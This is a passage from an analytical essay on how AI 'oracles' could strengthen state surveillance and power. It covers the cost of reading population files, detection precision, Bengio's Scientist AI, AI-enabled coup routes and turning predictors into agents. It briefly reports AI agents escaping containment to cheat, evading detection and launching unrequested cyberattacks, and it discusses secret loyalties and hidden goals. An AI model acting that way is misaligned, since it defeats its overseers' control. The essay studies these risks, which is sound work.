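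Michael told reporters that the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of its classified work off Claude by 10 September. It expected to finish that month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Soldiers using Maven, Palantir's system for analysing battlefield intelligence, now had newer versions of ChatGPT as well as Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI. Michael said they liked ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok faster than both, though he had a motive to say so. He also concluded, more generally, that the Pentagon should never again rely on a single model.

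Some officials still lacked a powerful assistant after the change of supplier. One who used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work, told Vincent that it could not read an inbox or run agents. With a private Claude subscription at home, the official could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government computers.

Anthropic's refusal therefore set the Pentagon's work back some months but did not leave it without a model. Several companies could do the job, and at least one was ready to sign the same day. If Claude had been far ahead of every rival, Hegseth might have carried out his other threat and tried to compel Anthropic to supply it. Civil liberties groups had already told Congress, in a letter reported in Axios' *Congress urged to probe Pentagon-Anthropic clash* (2026), that Americans should not have to rely on a private company as the last line of defence for their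 rights.

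## What an oracle would change in knowing a population

The surveillance that Anthropic refused to support depended on reading large amounts of data. American agencies could already buy location data and send officers to an address, but they had too few analysts to read all the data on sale. An AI oracle would end that shortage. How much this would add to a ruler's power depends on whether a shortage of readers was the main obstacle, and in four of the six cases something else mattered more.

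### The six cases by stage

Bold type marks the stage that did most to hold each government back.

| | Collecting | Recording | Interpreting | Deciding | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domesday survey | **Barons and villagers had to testify** | Quick, with about twenty scribes | Simple totals | Most disputes left for later | Existing courts and tax collectors |
| Dutch register | Mostly complete before the war | Very accurate | Too few clerks to trace grandparents | Up to the occupiers | **Depended on willing police** |
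| Stasi | Informers and opened mail | About 41 million cards | Fast by name, slow by description | **Leaders did not respond in 1989** | Huge crowds and no Soviet troops |
| Chinese famine | **Officials exaggerated harvests** | Further exaggeration at each level | No independent check | Quotas too high, relief too late | Officials took the grain |
| Digital surveillance in China | Cameras, phones and card readers | Databases only partly linked | **More footage than people could watch** | Local officials waiting for orders | Limited police time and money |
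| Israel and the United States | Intercepted calls, tax and benefit records | Huge stores of data, often separate | **Too few linguists and analysts** | Little proof needed in the West Bank, court challenges in the US | Soldiers and immigration officers |

Some of these judgements are close, especially for the Dutch register. But interpretation was the main obstacle only in the two most recent cases, where machines collect far more than people can read. An oracle would help these governments much more than it would have helped William or Mao.

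The problem of records being repurposed applies strongly to oracles. Old registers gave people some protection because they were inconvenient to repurpose. Lentz, for example, warned the Germans that tracing everyone's grandparents would take years. An oracle could sort a population by almost any category a later government chose, including ones that had never been recorded.

An oracle would damage people's trust in one another less than informers did. Using one doesn't require recruiting informers, and the Chinese students in Xu's study minded digital surveillance much less than human spies. But a ruler might still hire more informers to gather better material for the oracle.

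The benefits of being on a register could grow. A government could ask an oracle which widows had never claimed their pensions, instead of waiting for them to apply. But Xu's study of Chinese counties suggests that rulers pay for clinics partly because they cannot tell who would organise a revolt. If an oracle could tell them, they would have less reason to pay. Whether people on the register benefited overall would therefore depend a good deal on how cheaply and accurately an oracle could identify opponents.

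### The cost of reading every file

Take a hypothetical country of 16 million people, about the size of East Germany, whose police keep a file of 50,000 tokens on everyone. A token is a fragment of text, and AI companies charge by the token. At about three-quarters of a word each, 50,000 tokens come to 37,500 words. Someone who reads 250 words a minute would need two and a half hours for one file, and all the files would take

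16,000,000 × 2.5 hours = 40,000,000 hours

or 20,000 years of work at 2,000 hours a year. More than a fifth of the Stasi's 91,000 employees would have had to do nothing else for a year.

The files contain 800 billion tokens in all. Anthropic's *Pricing* gives the rates that ordinary customers paid in November 2026, with half off for those who can wait for their results:

| Model | Price per million tokens read | Cost of reading every file | Cost with the discount |
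|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Fable 5.2** | $8 | $6.4 million | $3.2 million |
| **Claude Haiku 5.5** | $0.10 | $80,000 | $40,000 |

Haiku is a small model for simple jobs such as sorting and extracting information. A government might use it for a first pass through its files and save Fable for the ones that looked interesting.

The text a model writes also costs money. At the full rates, a 500-token summary of each file would add $320,000 with Fable or $4,000 with Haiku. If Fable reasoned at length and wrote 10,000 tokens about each person, that would add another $6.4 million, which is still a small sum for a state.

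Anthropic might refuse such a customer, but other companies charge similar prices. Willison (2026), a programmer who tracks these prices, lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at the same rate as Fable, and small models from OpenAI and Meta at the same rate as Haiku for shorter texts. He also reports that the Chinese company Moonshot promised to publish the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) of its Kimi K3.1 Pro. A government with those weights and enough computers could run the model without any supplier's permission.

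*From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) argues that AI dramatically reduces the cost and labour of large-scale surveillance. This is plainly true of reading, but less true of the rest, since these estimates leave out the cameras, the informers, the scanning of paper files and the arrests. But AI entirely removes the protection people once had because the police could not read everything.

### Finding a few opponents among millions

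Suppose 80,000 people in the same hypothetical country, or one in 200, oppose the regime, and the oracle flags 90 percent of them. The quality of its list then depends on the false-positive rate, the share of everyone else it wrongly flags.

| | False-positive rate of 5% | False-positive rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| **Opponents flagged** | 72,000 | 72,000 |
| **Other people flagged** | 796,000 | 15,920 |
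| **Precision** | 8% | 82% |
| **Opponents missed** | 8,000 | 8,000 |

If the list wrongly includes 5 percent of the people who are not opponents, eleven out of twelve people on it are not opponents, because opponents are such a small share of the population.

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that better AI cannot free autocrats from the trade-off between missing opponents and punishing the wrong people, and that a perfect police state is "mathematically out of reach". In their example, a system that is 99 percent accurate scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It catches nearly all ten but also flags about 10,000 others.

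They are right about a perfect one, but a ruler may accept an imperfect one. The false-positive rate can also fall as systems improve. In the hypothetical country, a fall from 5 to 0.1 percent raises precision tenfold. In the example of the ten threats, if the system wrongly flagged one person in 100,000, about half the people it flagged would be real threats. Whether any system could be that accurate depends mostly on what the records contain.

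The police could also check the list before acting on it, as the Stasi did with many of its suspects. If a second test were as good as the first and made unrelated mistakes, it would raise precision from 8 to 62 percent. But an oracle that reread the same files would mostly repeat its mistakes, so the police would need new information about 868,000 people, more than 5 percent of the population. Pei thinks targeting even 2 percent could overwhelm China's system.

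A ruler who mainly feared missing an opponent might skip the check and give everyone on the list a punishment that takes little effort, such as refusing them passports. That can also cause unrest. During the pandemic, Chinese authorities gave people a green, yellow or red health code, and those with a red code had no workable way to appeal. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that such grievances built up until protests broke out in November 2022, and that the government then abruptly relaxed its controls. But the lockdowns also angered people whose codes were correct, so the episode is only moderate evidence that false positives cause protests.

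Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI works well when the police already have a suspect and want to confirm the person's identity or location. The historical evidence on selective repression therefore applies strongly to an oracle used against people the police already know about. It applies only weakly to one used against opponents whom nobody suspects, unless the oracle is very accurate.

### Views that people never voice

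In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei expected much greater accuracy. He thought it might be "frighteningly plausible" for AI to list everyone who disagrees with the government, "even if such disagreement isn't explicit in anything they say or do". In his account, a powerful system would break into computers and read the world's electronic communications. It might also listen to in-person conversations, if someone could build or take over the recording devices. It could then detect disloyalty early enough for the ruler to stamp it out.

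Part of this is more than an oracle could do, because Amodei defines powerful AI as a system that carries out long tasks on its own. Such a system could steal the messages as well as read them, while a ruler who had only an oracle would need another way to get them. That may be easy even in a democracy. Amodei says the US Constitution would probably allow the government to record everything people say to each other in public, and that until recently nobody could have sorted through so many conversations.

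Someone who keeps quiet in public may still complain to a sister by text message. If the police have the message, the oracle only has to read it, which current models can do. People who have told nobody are much harder to identify, because the oracle has to infer their opinions from other evidence.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, tested how well models do this. They took 3,511 users of the website Debate.org who had said whether they were Republicans or Democrats, and about 2,000 users of Reddit who were popular in one of two partisan forums there. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, read what these people had written elsewhere on the sites, guessed their party and said how confident it was. The researchers measured its success with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

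F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Random guessing would score about 0.5. With one text at a time, GPT-4o scored only 0.65 on Debate.org and 0.62 on Reddit. When Lee and colleagues combined each person's texts and counted only those about which it was most confident, it scored 0.69 on Debate.org and 0.80 on Reddit, even without any political discussions. Arguments about religion were nearly as revealing as arguments about politics, while sport and music were less revealing. Mentions of Tesla or Taylor Swift were often clues.

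This task was easier than a secret policeman's because many of these users had advertised their politics and the two parties were equally common in the sample. Suppose an oracle were roughly as accurate as GPT-4o was on Reddit, so that it found 80 percent of the 80,000 opponents in the hypothetical country and wrongly flagged 20 percent of everyone else. Only about 2 percent of the people it flagged would be opponents. Taylor Swift is also a clue to a user's politics partly because Americans argue about her in public. There may be fewer such clues to learn from where opposition is illegal.

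In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested whether a detailed file on a person lets a model predict that person's opinions. They gave a model people's answers to more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities and preferences. They then had it predict how each person would answer new questions in 19 studies, on subjects from politics to luxury goods.

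| What the model knew about each person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| **14 facts, such as age, religion and party** | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| **Answers to more than 500 questions** | 74.8% | 0.20 |

Accuracy here means how close the predictions came on each question's scale, and random answers score 63 percent. The correlation is more informative because it shows whether the model can distinguish one person from another. It is weak, at 0.20, and most of it came from the 14 basic facts.

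Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, analyzed these data and three other datasets. After subtracting the average answer to each question, they found that the models explained between 1.8 and 10.8 percent of the remaining differences between people, with the highest figure in a political survey. In all four datasets, guessing the average answer for everyone was more accurate than using the model.

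When the same people answered the same questions about four weeks later, some 61 percent of the differences between them persisted, so the models missed a great deal of variation that was not random. The models did better on politics than on other subjects. On questions about support for policies, the model picked up about a quarter of the lasting differences specific to a question, and on the other questions almost none.

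A stronger oracle might do better with the same files. Ahn and colleagues found that a simple statistical method extracted two to three times as much from the records as the language model did. But that method learned from other people's honest answers to the same questions, and a feared ruler cannot get honest answers by asking. The ruler could use known dissidents as examples instead, but they may differ from those still hidden. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better than the older GPT-4.1 in one of these tests. None of the studies covers newer models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra.

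On this evidence, Amodei's claim is convincing for people who have voiced dissent somewhere the police can reach, but weak for those who have never voiced it. His list would also include anyone who disagreed with the government about anything. In most countries that would be a large part of the population, and the police could not do much with a list that long. In Kuran's model, a regime could know that everybody detested it and still not know when they would act.

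People would also adapt to an oracle. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025) models people who decide how much dissent to express by weighing their desire to speak, their boldness and the risk of punishment. In such a model, people benefit from silence because it is safe. If an oracle flagged quiet people as well, silence would be less safe, and some of them might decide they had little to lose by speaking. Others would probably leave their phones at home to avoid being tracked.

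### The people who keep the files

Rulers have always needed people to keep their files, and those people could use the files for their own ends. J. Edgar Hoover led the FBI and its predecessor from 1924 until his death in 1972, and kept sensitive material about politicians in his own office, apart from the main files. None of the eight presidents he served under dismissed him. Fear of what he knew was probably only one reason, since he was also popular with the public and had powerful friends in Congress. After he died, his secretary, Helen Gandy, destroyed the files he had called personal, so it is hard to say how much anyone had to fear from them.

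A custodian like Hoover has power because he controls the ruler's access to information. A president who wanted to know what the FBI had on a senator had to ask Hoover, who could choose what to send and learned from the request what the president was interested in. A ruler with an oracle could search the files directly, including whatever the police had collected about the ruler. A custodian would therefore have less of this leverage, as long as the ruler controls who may ask the oracle.

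But the system's administrators would decide who could search which records, and they might keep a log of every question. A log of the ruler's questions would show whom the ruler distrusted, which would be more useful to a plotter than most of the files. People who can change the records also have power. In 2022, depositors in Henan province wanted to protest after a banking scandal, and local officials reportedly stopped them from travelling by switching their health codes, which were meant for disease control, to red.

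A stolen archive is also more dangerous when it is cheap to read. A thief who took the Stasi's files in 1989 would have needed many lorries to move them and a huge staff to read them. A police chief or foreign government that secretly copied the hypothetical country's 800 billion tokens could have a small model read them for $80,000. The ruler would have fewer custodians than before, but any one of them could steal the whole archive.

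The company that supplies the oracle may also be a custodian. The American military used Anthropic's AI in a major operation in the Middle East while the government was calling the company a threat to national security (WBUR, 2026). Unlike Hoover, Anthropic could not see what its customer was asking.

OpenAI's arrangement with the Pentagon may raise the same difficulty. *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (Windows on Theory, 2026), written by someone at OpenAI, welcomes the two sides' explicit understanding that there would be no mass surveillance of Americans, including through the analysis of data that anyone can buy. It also says that carrying out this understanding matters more than the wording of the contract. OpenAI would need to know something about the questions the Pentagon asked to check that it was keeping to the understanding. That would protect Americans better,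 but it would also give a private company some of the kind of knowledge that made Hoover hard to fire.

### False data

In *Spirals of Delusion*, Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) argue that AI could leave autocrats worse informed. Every government needs to find out whether its policies worked. In a democracy, voters, journalists and opposition parties tell it, though often poorly. An autocrat has silenced most of these people, so machine learning looks like a good substitute. But the machine learns from data that frightened officials and citizens supply, and from records that reflect the ruler's prejudices. Its results seem objective and confirm what the ruler already thought.

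They give the example of Wuhan, where Covid-19 first appeared in late 2019. China had built an online system for reporting diseases after the SARS outbreak of 2003, but local officials did not use it. They punished a doctor who had raised the alarm, and kept announcing no new cases until important political meetings were over.

Farrell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop when the police train a system on their own arrests. Suppose that two districts have equally many opponents, but the police distrust the first, so they send 80 informers there and 20 to the second. If every two informers expose one opponent, the police make 40 arrests in the first district and 10 in the second. A system trained only on those arrests would rate the first district four times as disloyal as the second, and the police would send even more informers there.

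An oracle might detect the mistake if it also had records of where the informers were, since both districts produced one arrest for every two informers. False records often conflict with other records. During China's famine, provinces sold grain back to starving villages while reporting excellent harvests to Beijing. An oracle that had both sets of figures could have detected the conflict at once. Farrell and colleagues did not consider a system that could check data like this, because they were writing just before ChatGPT appeared, and mainly about systems that find patterns in data.

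The reply works only if some of the records are independent of the people who are lying. Officials who control every figure can make them all agree, and could do it faster with a language model. Finding a contradiction also does not reveal the true number. Anastasopoulos and Lian add that local officials shape their lies to what the ruler wants to hear, reporting fewer incidents when their leaders ask for stability and exaggerating threats when their leaders ask for vigilance. Distortion therefore carries over strongly where officials are the only source, and more weakly where cameras, payments or a rival agency provide another.

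The ruler also has to want the truth. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine* presents a model in which repression and bad decisions reinforce each other. A dictator who has repressed people has more to lose if he loses power, so he chooses subordinates more for loyalty than for competence, and they give him worse advice. An oracle could ease this problem, because it would be competent and could not lead a coup. But the loyal subordinates would still collect its facts. A ruler who punished people for bad news might also demand a model that avoided it, as Chinese chatbots already avoid the Tiananmen crackdown.

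### Whether states would still need to simplify

The officials in Scott's history simplified their records partly because nobody could have processed the details, but an oracle could. Villagers might describe in their own words who takes the crop from a field and whose animals graze the stubble afterwards, and the tax office could ask the oracle what each family owed without having to name a single owner for every plot. With an oracle, the German foresters could have kept notes on fodder and medicinal bark alongside their counts of trees.

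Someone would still have to supply the descriptions, and people never put much of their local knowledge into words. Asking many questions would also be expensive. If the police in the hypothetical country asked 1,000 questions a day about the whole population, having Haiku read every file for each question would cost $80 million a day. Having it read 500-token summaries instead would cost $800,000 a day. The police would probably use the summaries, which would leave out 99 percent of each file. The summaries would be abridged maps of the kind Scott described, except that a machine would have decided what to omit.

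Laws also need categories. An oracle could judge each family's circumstances separately, but people would then find it hard to predict their taxes or to show a court that a neighbour in the same position paid less. The ruler would still be one person with a few hours a day, and so would want the oracle's answer on a page.

People also change their behaviour to suit the system that assesses them. *Seeing Like a Data Structure* mentions restaurants that have named themselves "Thai Food Near Me" to do well in searches, and Amazon drivers who hang phones in trees to trick the company's software. Citizens and officials would likewise learn what to write to get a good assessment from an oracle. A state with an oracle would have less need to simplify what it records, because it could keep far more detail than before, but it would still have a strong need to simplify when making decisions.

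### Whether the tax bargain would survive

Taxpayers could bargain with rulers partly because they knew what they owned and the rulers did not. In the earlier example of a 10-shilling tax, people who hid their property had a 20 percent chance of paying 30 shillings. Hiding therefore cost them 6 shillings on average, and the ruler had to offer a benefit worth at least 4 shillings to persuade them to pay the tax. If an oracle raised the chance of discovery to 30 percent, hiding would cost 9 shillings on average, and a benefit worth 1 shilling would be enough.

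An oracle would probably raise that chance most for people with complicated records. A landlord who owns flats through a chain of companies relies partly on tax inspectors being too busy to connect the documents, whereas a market trader who deals in cash leaves few documents to connect. William's barons and Tanzania's educated families gained the most from the old bargain, and people like them might lose the most from an oracle. But they could also use AI to hide their property better, or move it abroad.

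A government that knows what people have must still get them to pay, as Kananga's tax collectors found. With an oracle, people would have little bargaining power over information, but they would still have strong bargaining power over payment wherever collection is expensive and they can refuse. Wage earners in rich countries lost most of both kinds of bargaining power long before AI, because employers report their pay and deduct the tax. They influence how the government spends that tax mainly through elections.

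## What the absence of agency limits and what it does not

An oracle cannot collect a tax or arrest anyone. Some AI researchers see this as a reason to build oracles instead of agents. Their main worry is what a powerful machine might do on its own. Building oracles offers less protection against what the machine's owner might do with it.

### The case for building an oracle

The most developed proposal comes from a group led by Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern deep learning possible. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Scientist AI" with two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the available data. An inference machine takes a question and a possible answer, and uses those theories to estimate the probability that the answer is right. It keeps no memory between questions.

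They argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, some means of acting on the world, and goals. The Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals, and it could only report a probability. It should therefore have no reason to deceive people or resist shutdown. The design addresses a real problem. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) discusses recent incidents in which AI agents escaped their containment to cheat on tasks, tried to avoid detection and launched cyberattacks that nobody had asked for.

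Misuse by the owner is a different problem. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* warns that a user could have a Scientist AI design biological weapons, write propaganda for particular voters or work out "strategies for suppressing opposition". The paper proposes a second copy of the system as a safeguard. This copy would estimate the probability that a question or answer will cause harm, and block it if the probability is too high. The paper adds that technical measures will not be enough without laws and treaties.

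Bengio founded a non-profit organisation, LawZero, in June 2025 to build the system. A year later Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, gave a mathematical argument that training is very unlikely to produce a predictor with dangerous goals of its own. They would label most training texts as claims that somebody made, so that the system learns to explain what people write instead of imitating it. They would also never reward it for what happens in the world after it answers. Under these and other assumptions,

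probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

Here *R* is the share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones that fit the data equally well, taken at whatever level of fit makes that share largest. *C* is the largest factor by which training could increase that share.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) argues that *R* should be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. Suppose that to cause such harm, a predictor would have to misjudge 100 risky moments with each of 100 users, and that 1 percent of predictors would make any given error. If the errors were independent, the share of predictors making all 10,000 would be 0.01<sup>10,000</sup>, or 10<sup>−20,000</sup>. But a hidden goal would make the errors depend on one another, and nobody can yet calculate *R* or *C* directly. The argument gives reason for optimism about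 hidden goals but does not measure the risk. It also does not cover people who deliberately use an honest predictor to do harm, as the paper acknowledges.

The safeguard in this design depends on its owner too. The system withholds an answer if giving it would raise the log-odds of a harmful event by at least a threshold α:

ln(*p*<sub>1</sub> / (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)) − ln(*p*<sub>0</sub> / (1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>)) ≥ α

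where *p*<sub>1</sub> is the estimated chance of the event if the system answers and *p*<sub>0</sub> the chance if it does not. If an answer would raise the chance of a coup from 1 to 2 percent, the left side is about 0.70. The system would withhold the answer if α were 0.5 and give it if α were 1.

People have to choose both the threshold and the event. Bengio and colleagues suggest, as one example, a concentration of economic, computational or political resources in a single actor. A ruler could instead choose their own fall from power, and the same safeguard would then withhold answers that might help the opposition.

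In *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*, Goldman (2026) reports that Bengio said that even a safe method could be misused "in the wrong hands for political reasons" and that LawZero's board should help keep the organisation's work from becoming "a tool of domination". The board can decide whom LawZero works with, but it has no authority over a government that builds its own version from the published papers.

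The Scientist AI is still in development. LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany had promised up to 300 million Canadian dollars for it in September 2026. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. They will first be used to check the actions of other companies' AI systems and block the risky ones.

### The people who carry out orders

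A ruler who had only an oracle would still depend on people to arrest, guard and shoot. Ball (2026), in *Introducing Intelligence Age*, the first post on a blog by OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, explains that political power has always rested on the work of soldiers, police and officials, and on taxes from people who had to be willing to pay. In future, autonomous weapons might replace the soldiers, software might replace most of the officials, and data centres might earn the revenue that governments now raise by taxing people's work. Ball fears that the public would then have almost nothing to bargain with, even if elections continued.

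An oracle could not replace a soldier, but it could do much of the work of officials who read, assess and advise. It might also make a ruler less dependent on taxpayers, because a government that owned the best oracle could sell its answers, much as other governments sell oil.

Ball's history is broadly right, but it makes people's refusal sound like a more dependable check than it has been. Chinese officials took grain from starving villages, and regular Dutch police arrested almost a fifth of the country's Jews. These governments needed only the cooperation of the people who carried out their orders, which is much easier to get than the consent of everyone affected. In Leipzig in 1989, nobody ordered the troops to shoot, so we don't know whether they would have refused.

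People may also refuse some orders more readily than others. An officer who would not fire on a crowd of neighbours might still arrest one man at his flat. If an oracle identified the organisers of a protest early enough, the ruler could have them quietly arrested and would not have to rely on the army's willingness to shoot.

The oracle could also help the ruler decide whom to trust with an order. Suppose an order passes through five officers, each of whom is 90 percent likely to obey. The chance that all five obey is 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 59 percent. If the oracle helped the ruler find officers who were each 98 percent likely to obey, the chance would rise to 90 percent. Finding them would take good records, but officers have good reason to hide their doubts, and language models have so far been poor at predicting views that people never voice. These figures also hold only if the officers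 decide independently, whereas officers watch one another and one refusal may lead to more.

An oracle would replace clerks and analysts who could also have refused to do the work or told others about it. Former soldiers of Unit 8200 could describe how the unit looked for blackmail material because they had done the work themselves. Amodei warns that AI tools need so few people to operate them that a democratic government could get around the safeguards that normally keep its security services from turning on its own population. With an oracle, nearly everyone who could still refuse would be at the last of the five stages, which is acting.

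### Which routes to a coup need agents

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, examined how one person or a very small group might use AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. They identified three new dangers:

- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to them.
- The people who build AI systems could give them secret loyalties. Military robots might pass every security test and later carry out a coup.
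- A few people could have exclusive access to AI that surpasses humans at strategic planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons development, and use it to gain power until they could stage a coup.

They were writing about advanced AI in general and did not separate oracles from agents. Applied to an oracle, their argument comes out roughly like this:

| Route | Does the AI have to act? | What answers alone could do |
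|---|---|---|
| **Replacing soldiers and police** | Yes | Help choose obedient people |
| **Replacing officials** | Partly | Assess cases and draft decisions for someone to sign |
| **Secret loyalties** | Yes, for robots | Slant the advice that other users get |
| **Strategic planning** | No | Supply the plan |
| **Persuasion** | No | Write the messages, which ordinary software can send |
| **Hacking** | Partly | Find the flaw and write the program, which someone has to run |
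| **Weapons development** | Partly | Supply the design, which people have to build |

Limiting AI to answering questions would rule out a robot army but leave most of the danger from exclusive access to it. A plotter outside the government would still need to recruit people for a coup, and each person approached might report it. An oracle would be more useful to someone already in office. A president can weaken courts and elections through a series of lawful-looking orders, which officials are used to obeying.

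### Strategic advice

Amodei calls an AI adviser of this kind a "virtual Bismarck", after Otto von Bismarck, the Prussian minister who united Germany in 1871. It could advise on diplomacy, military strategy and economic policy, and work out how a ruler could best use surveillance, propaganda and autonomous weapons to seize power.

The real Bismarck's career shows how much a clever adviser can achieve when officials obey. In 1862 the Prussian parliament would not approve a budget that paid for army reform. Bismarck argued that the constitution did not cover such a deadlock, so the government had to carry on. For four years it taxed and spent without an approved budget. After Prussia defeated Austria in 1866, parliament approved the spending after the fact. An oracle could have supplied Bismarck's legal argument and perhaps advised him on timing, but the government also needed tax collectors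 who kept working and an army that won.

Bismarck also had power over his king. He repeatedly threatened to resign, and Wilhelm I usually gave way. An oracle could not resign or build a following, so a ruler would get the advice without having to share power with the adviser.

It is uncertain how good that advice would be. A chess program can learn from the results of millions of games, but a ruler who tries to split an opposition coalition gets one attempt and never learns what would have happened otherwise. Opponents also react, and they may have AI advisers of their own. But the advice would not have to be brilliant to be useful to a ruler who had chosen ministers for loyalty rather than ability.

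Strategic advice from an AI would also be hard to ban. Amodei wants an absolute prohibition on domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda, but he finds it harder to draw a line for strategic advice because democracies have legitimate uses for it. The wording of a question often reveals little about the asker's purpose, since someone who asks how to reorganise the courts may want faster trials or more obedient judges.

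Once the ruler has a good plan, the remaining protection depends on what the plan requires. A program that breaks into a computer works as soon as somebody runs it, and an emergency decree may need only a signature. But arresting 5,000 people on a list takes hundreds of officers, vehicles and cells. The oracle's lack of agency is therefore a weak barrier to the program and the decree, and a much stronger one to the arrests.

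### What everyone else is told

An owner could keep an honest oracle for private use and give the public a different one. Amodei, who heads an AI company himself, worries about companies as well as governments. Some companies are in daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of users, and could use their products to change those users' opinions. He thinks a personal AI agent that got to know someone over years would be far more persuasive than today's social media. A chatbot that remembered earlier conversations could do the same without being an agent.

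The owner might not need to make the system lie. Bengio and colleagues accept that somebody could choose the training data or the system's starting assumptions so that its honest conclusions led to harm. It might also be enough to have the system refuse certain questions. In Kuran's account of revolutions, people who detest a regime may stay at home because each is waiting for others to go first. If an oracle truthfully told them how many of their neighbours would join a protest, they might all come out on the same day. A ruler would want to know that number and have the oracle refuse to tell anyone else.

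Citizens would have trouble telling why a system refused to answer them. It might decline to reveal their neighbours' political views to protect the neighbours, which would be a good reason, or to protect the ruler.

### Turning an oracle into an agent

All these limits assume that the oracle stays an oracle, but turning one into an agent is fairly easy. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes how. A user asks what an agent would do to achieve some goal, has a program carry out the answer, reports what happened and asks again. If the system gives only probabilities, the program can compare several possible actions and choose the action *a* that maximises

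*P*(goal | everything that has happened so far, *a*)

Suppose a government wants a strike to end within a week. The oracle estimates a 20 percent chance of this if the government waits, 35 percent if it arrests the leaders and 55 percent if it raises wages. A program picks the option with the highest estimate and instructs the payroll system to raise wages. The next morning it adds the day's news and queries the oracle about the next step. Together, the oracle and the program pursue a goal, even though the oracle still has none of its own.

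The Scientist AI's designers intend something similar. *AI Safety* (2026) describes a predictor without agency and a surrounding program, called a "scaffold", that receives the goal, makes the plan and proposes actions such as installing a software update. LawZero is already researching agents of this kind. In its design, the predictor checks each action for harm before the program takes it, but an owner who controls the program can remove the check.

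A commenter on the online summary of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* objected that the line between agents and other systems was never sharp, because a program that rates chess moves becomes a chess player as soon as somebody plays the moves it rates highest. Another commenter replied that training still matters, because a system trained to achieve long-term results in the world is much more likely to become a dangerous agent than one trained only on its answers. Both points can be true, since the reply concerns goals that a machine might develop by itself, whereas a ruler would be adding a goal from outside.

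A converted oracle might not be a very good agent. Someone or something would have to ask it new questions at every step and think of the actions worth comparing. It could act only through the equipment its owner connected to it. With access to payroll and email it could replace some officials, but it could not replace the police until robots or drones could do their work. Amodei fears that stage most, because one person or a handful could then operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

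AI companies have mostly gone straight to building agents. The strongest public models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, can already write and run code, use other software and finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. A government that used one of them only to answer questions would have an agent with its tools switched off. The owner could switch them back on whenever keeping the model an oracle became inconvenient.

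The temptation would be strong. Goldman quotes Bengio as calling the pressure to automate work and reduce costs "irresistible". The Pentagon official who used Claude at home to do four hours of government work in 20 minutes had an obvious reason to want similar tools at the office.

Some rulers might hold back from turning a predictor into an agent for fear that the agent would disobey them or pursue its own goals. If the Scientist AI works, it will weaken that fear, because an agent built on an honest predictor should pursue only the goal its owner gives it. Bengio's research could therefore make this conversion more attractive to a dictator, even if it also makes AI much safer in most people's hands.

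### Equal access for citizens, courts and journalists

People other than the ruler could also have oracles. Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI developers share their most capable systems with several independent parties, so that no small group has them to itself. Amodei argues that people can resist the tools of autocracy only if they have comparably powerful AI. Even if several great powers balanced one another, each could still repress its own population if that population had no such AI.

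Ball also wants broad access, but not for every capability. In his view, a world where any malicious individual could easily harm thousands of people would be out of balance too. That is a good reason to restrict help with making weapons, but not to stop a journalist from asking about a government's spending.

Even with the same oracle, citizens and the state would not know the same things. The state has files on people's taxes, journeys and phone calls, but people have few files on the state. A ruler could ask which judges were in debt, while the judges could not ask which of them the ruler had been investigating. To question the government usefully, people outside it would need particular records:

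| Who is asking | Question | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| **A journalist** | Do ministers' relatives own companies that win state contracts? | Contracts, payments and the companies' real owners |
| **A member of parliament** | Are the harvest figures true? | Original reports from several agencies, as well as the totals |
| **A court** | Does police software flag people from one district more often for the same behaviour? | What the software received, what it recommended and what happened afterwards |
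| **A citizen** | Who has looked at my file, and why? | A log of every search and question |

The cost of reading such records would rarely be an obstacle. A million pages of 500 words each contain about 670 million tokens. At November 2026 prices, a newspaper could have Fable read them all for about $5,300, or Haiku for less than $70. Journalists have already learned a good deal about the Chinese police from purchasing documents, but the Chinese government decides whether to keep publishing them.

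Some of these records also contain private facts about other people. A court testing police software for bias would need to look at the files of people the software had flagged, and might have to do so in confidence. Ball suggests a principle of "bounded legibility", under which people could trace an AI system's high-stakes actions to a responsible person or organisation but could still use AI anonymously in many settings. He does not yet say how this would work. The principle also fits agents better than oracles, because an oracle takes no actions to trace.

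The nearest equivalent for an oracle would be a record of the questions officials asked it and the answers they got. A ruler who talks to a minister in private may leave no trace, but a computer can keep every word of a conversation with an oracle. If a president asked the oracle how to postpone an election, a court or parliamentary committee that held the record could find out before the president tried it. The court or committee would need to control the logging, since a president who controlled it could switch it off.

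People outside the government would also need to be able to use what they learned. An oracle might help a newspaper prove that a minister had stolen public money, but a prosecutor would have to bring the case and the police make the arrest. If the prosecutor and police answered only to the ruler, the proof might achieve little before the next election.

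## Limits on state records and whether they would bind an oracle

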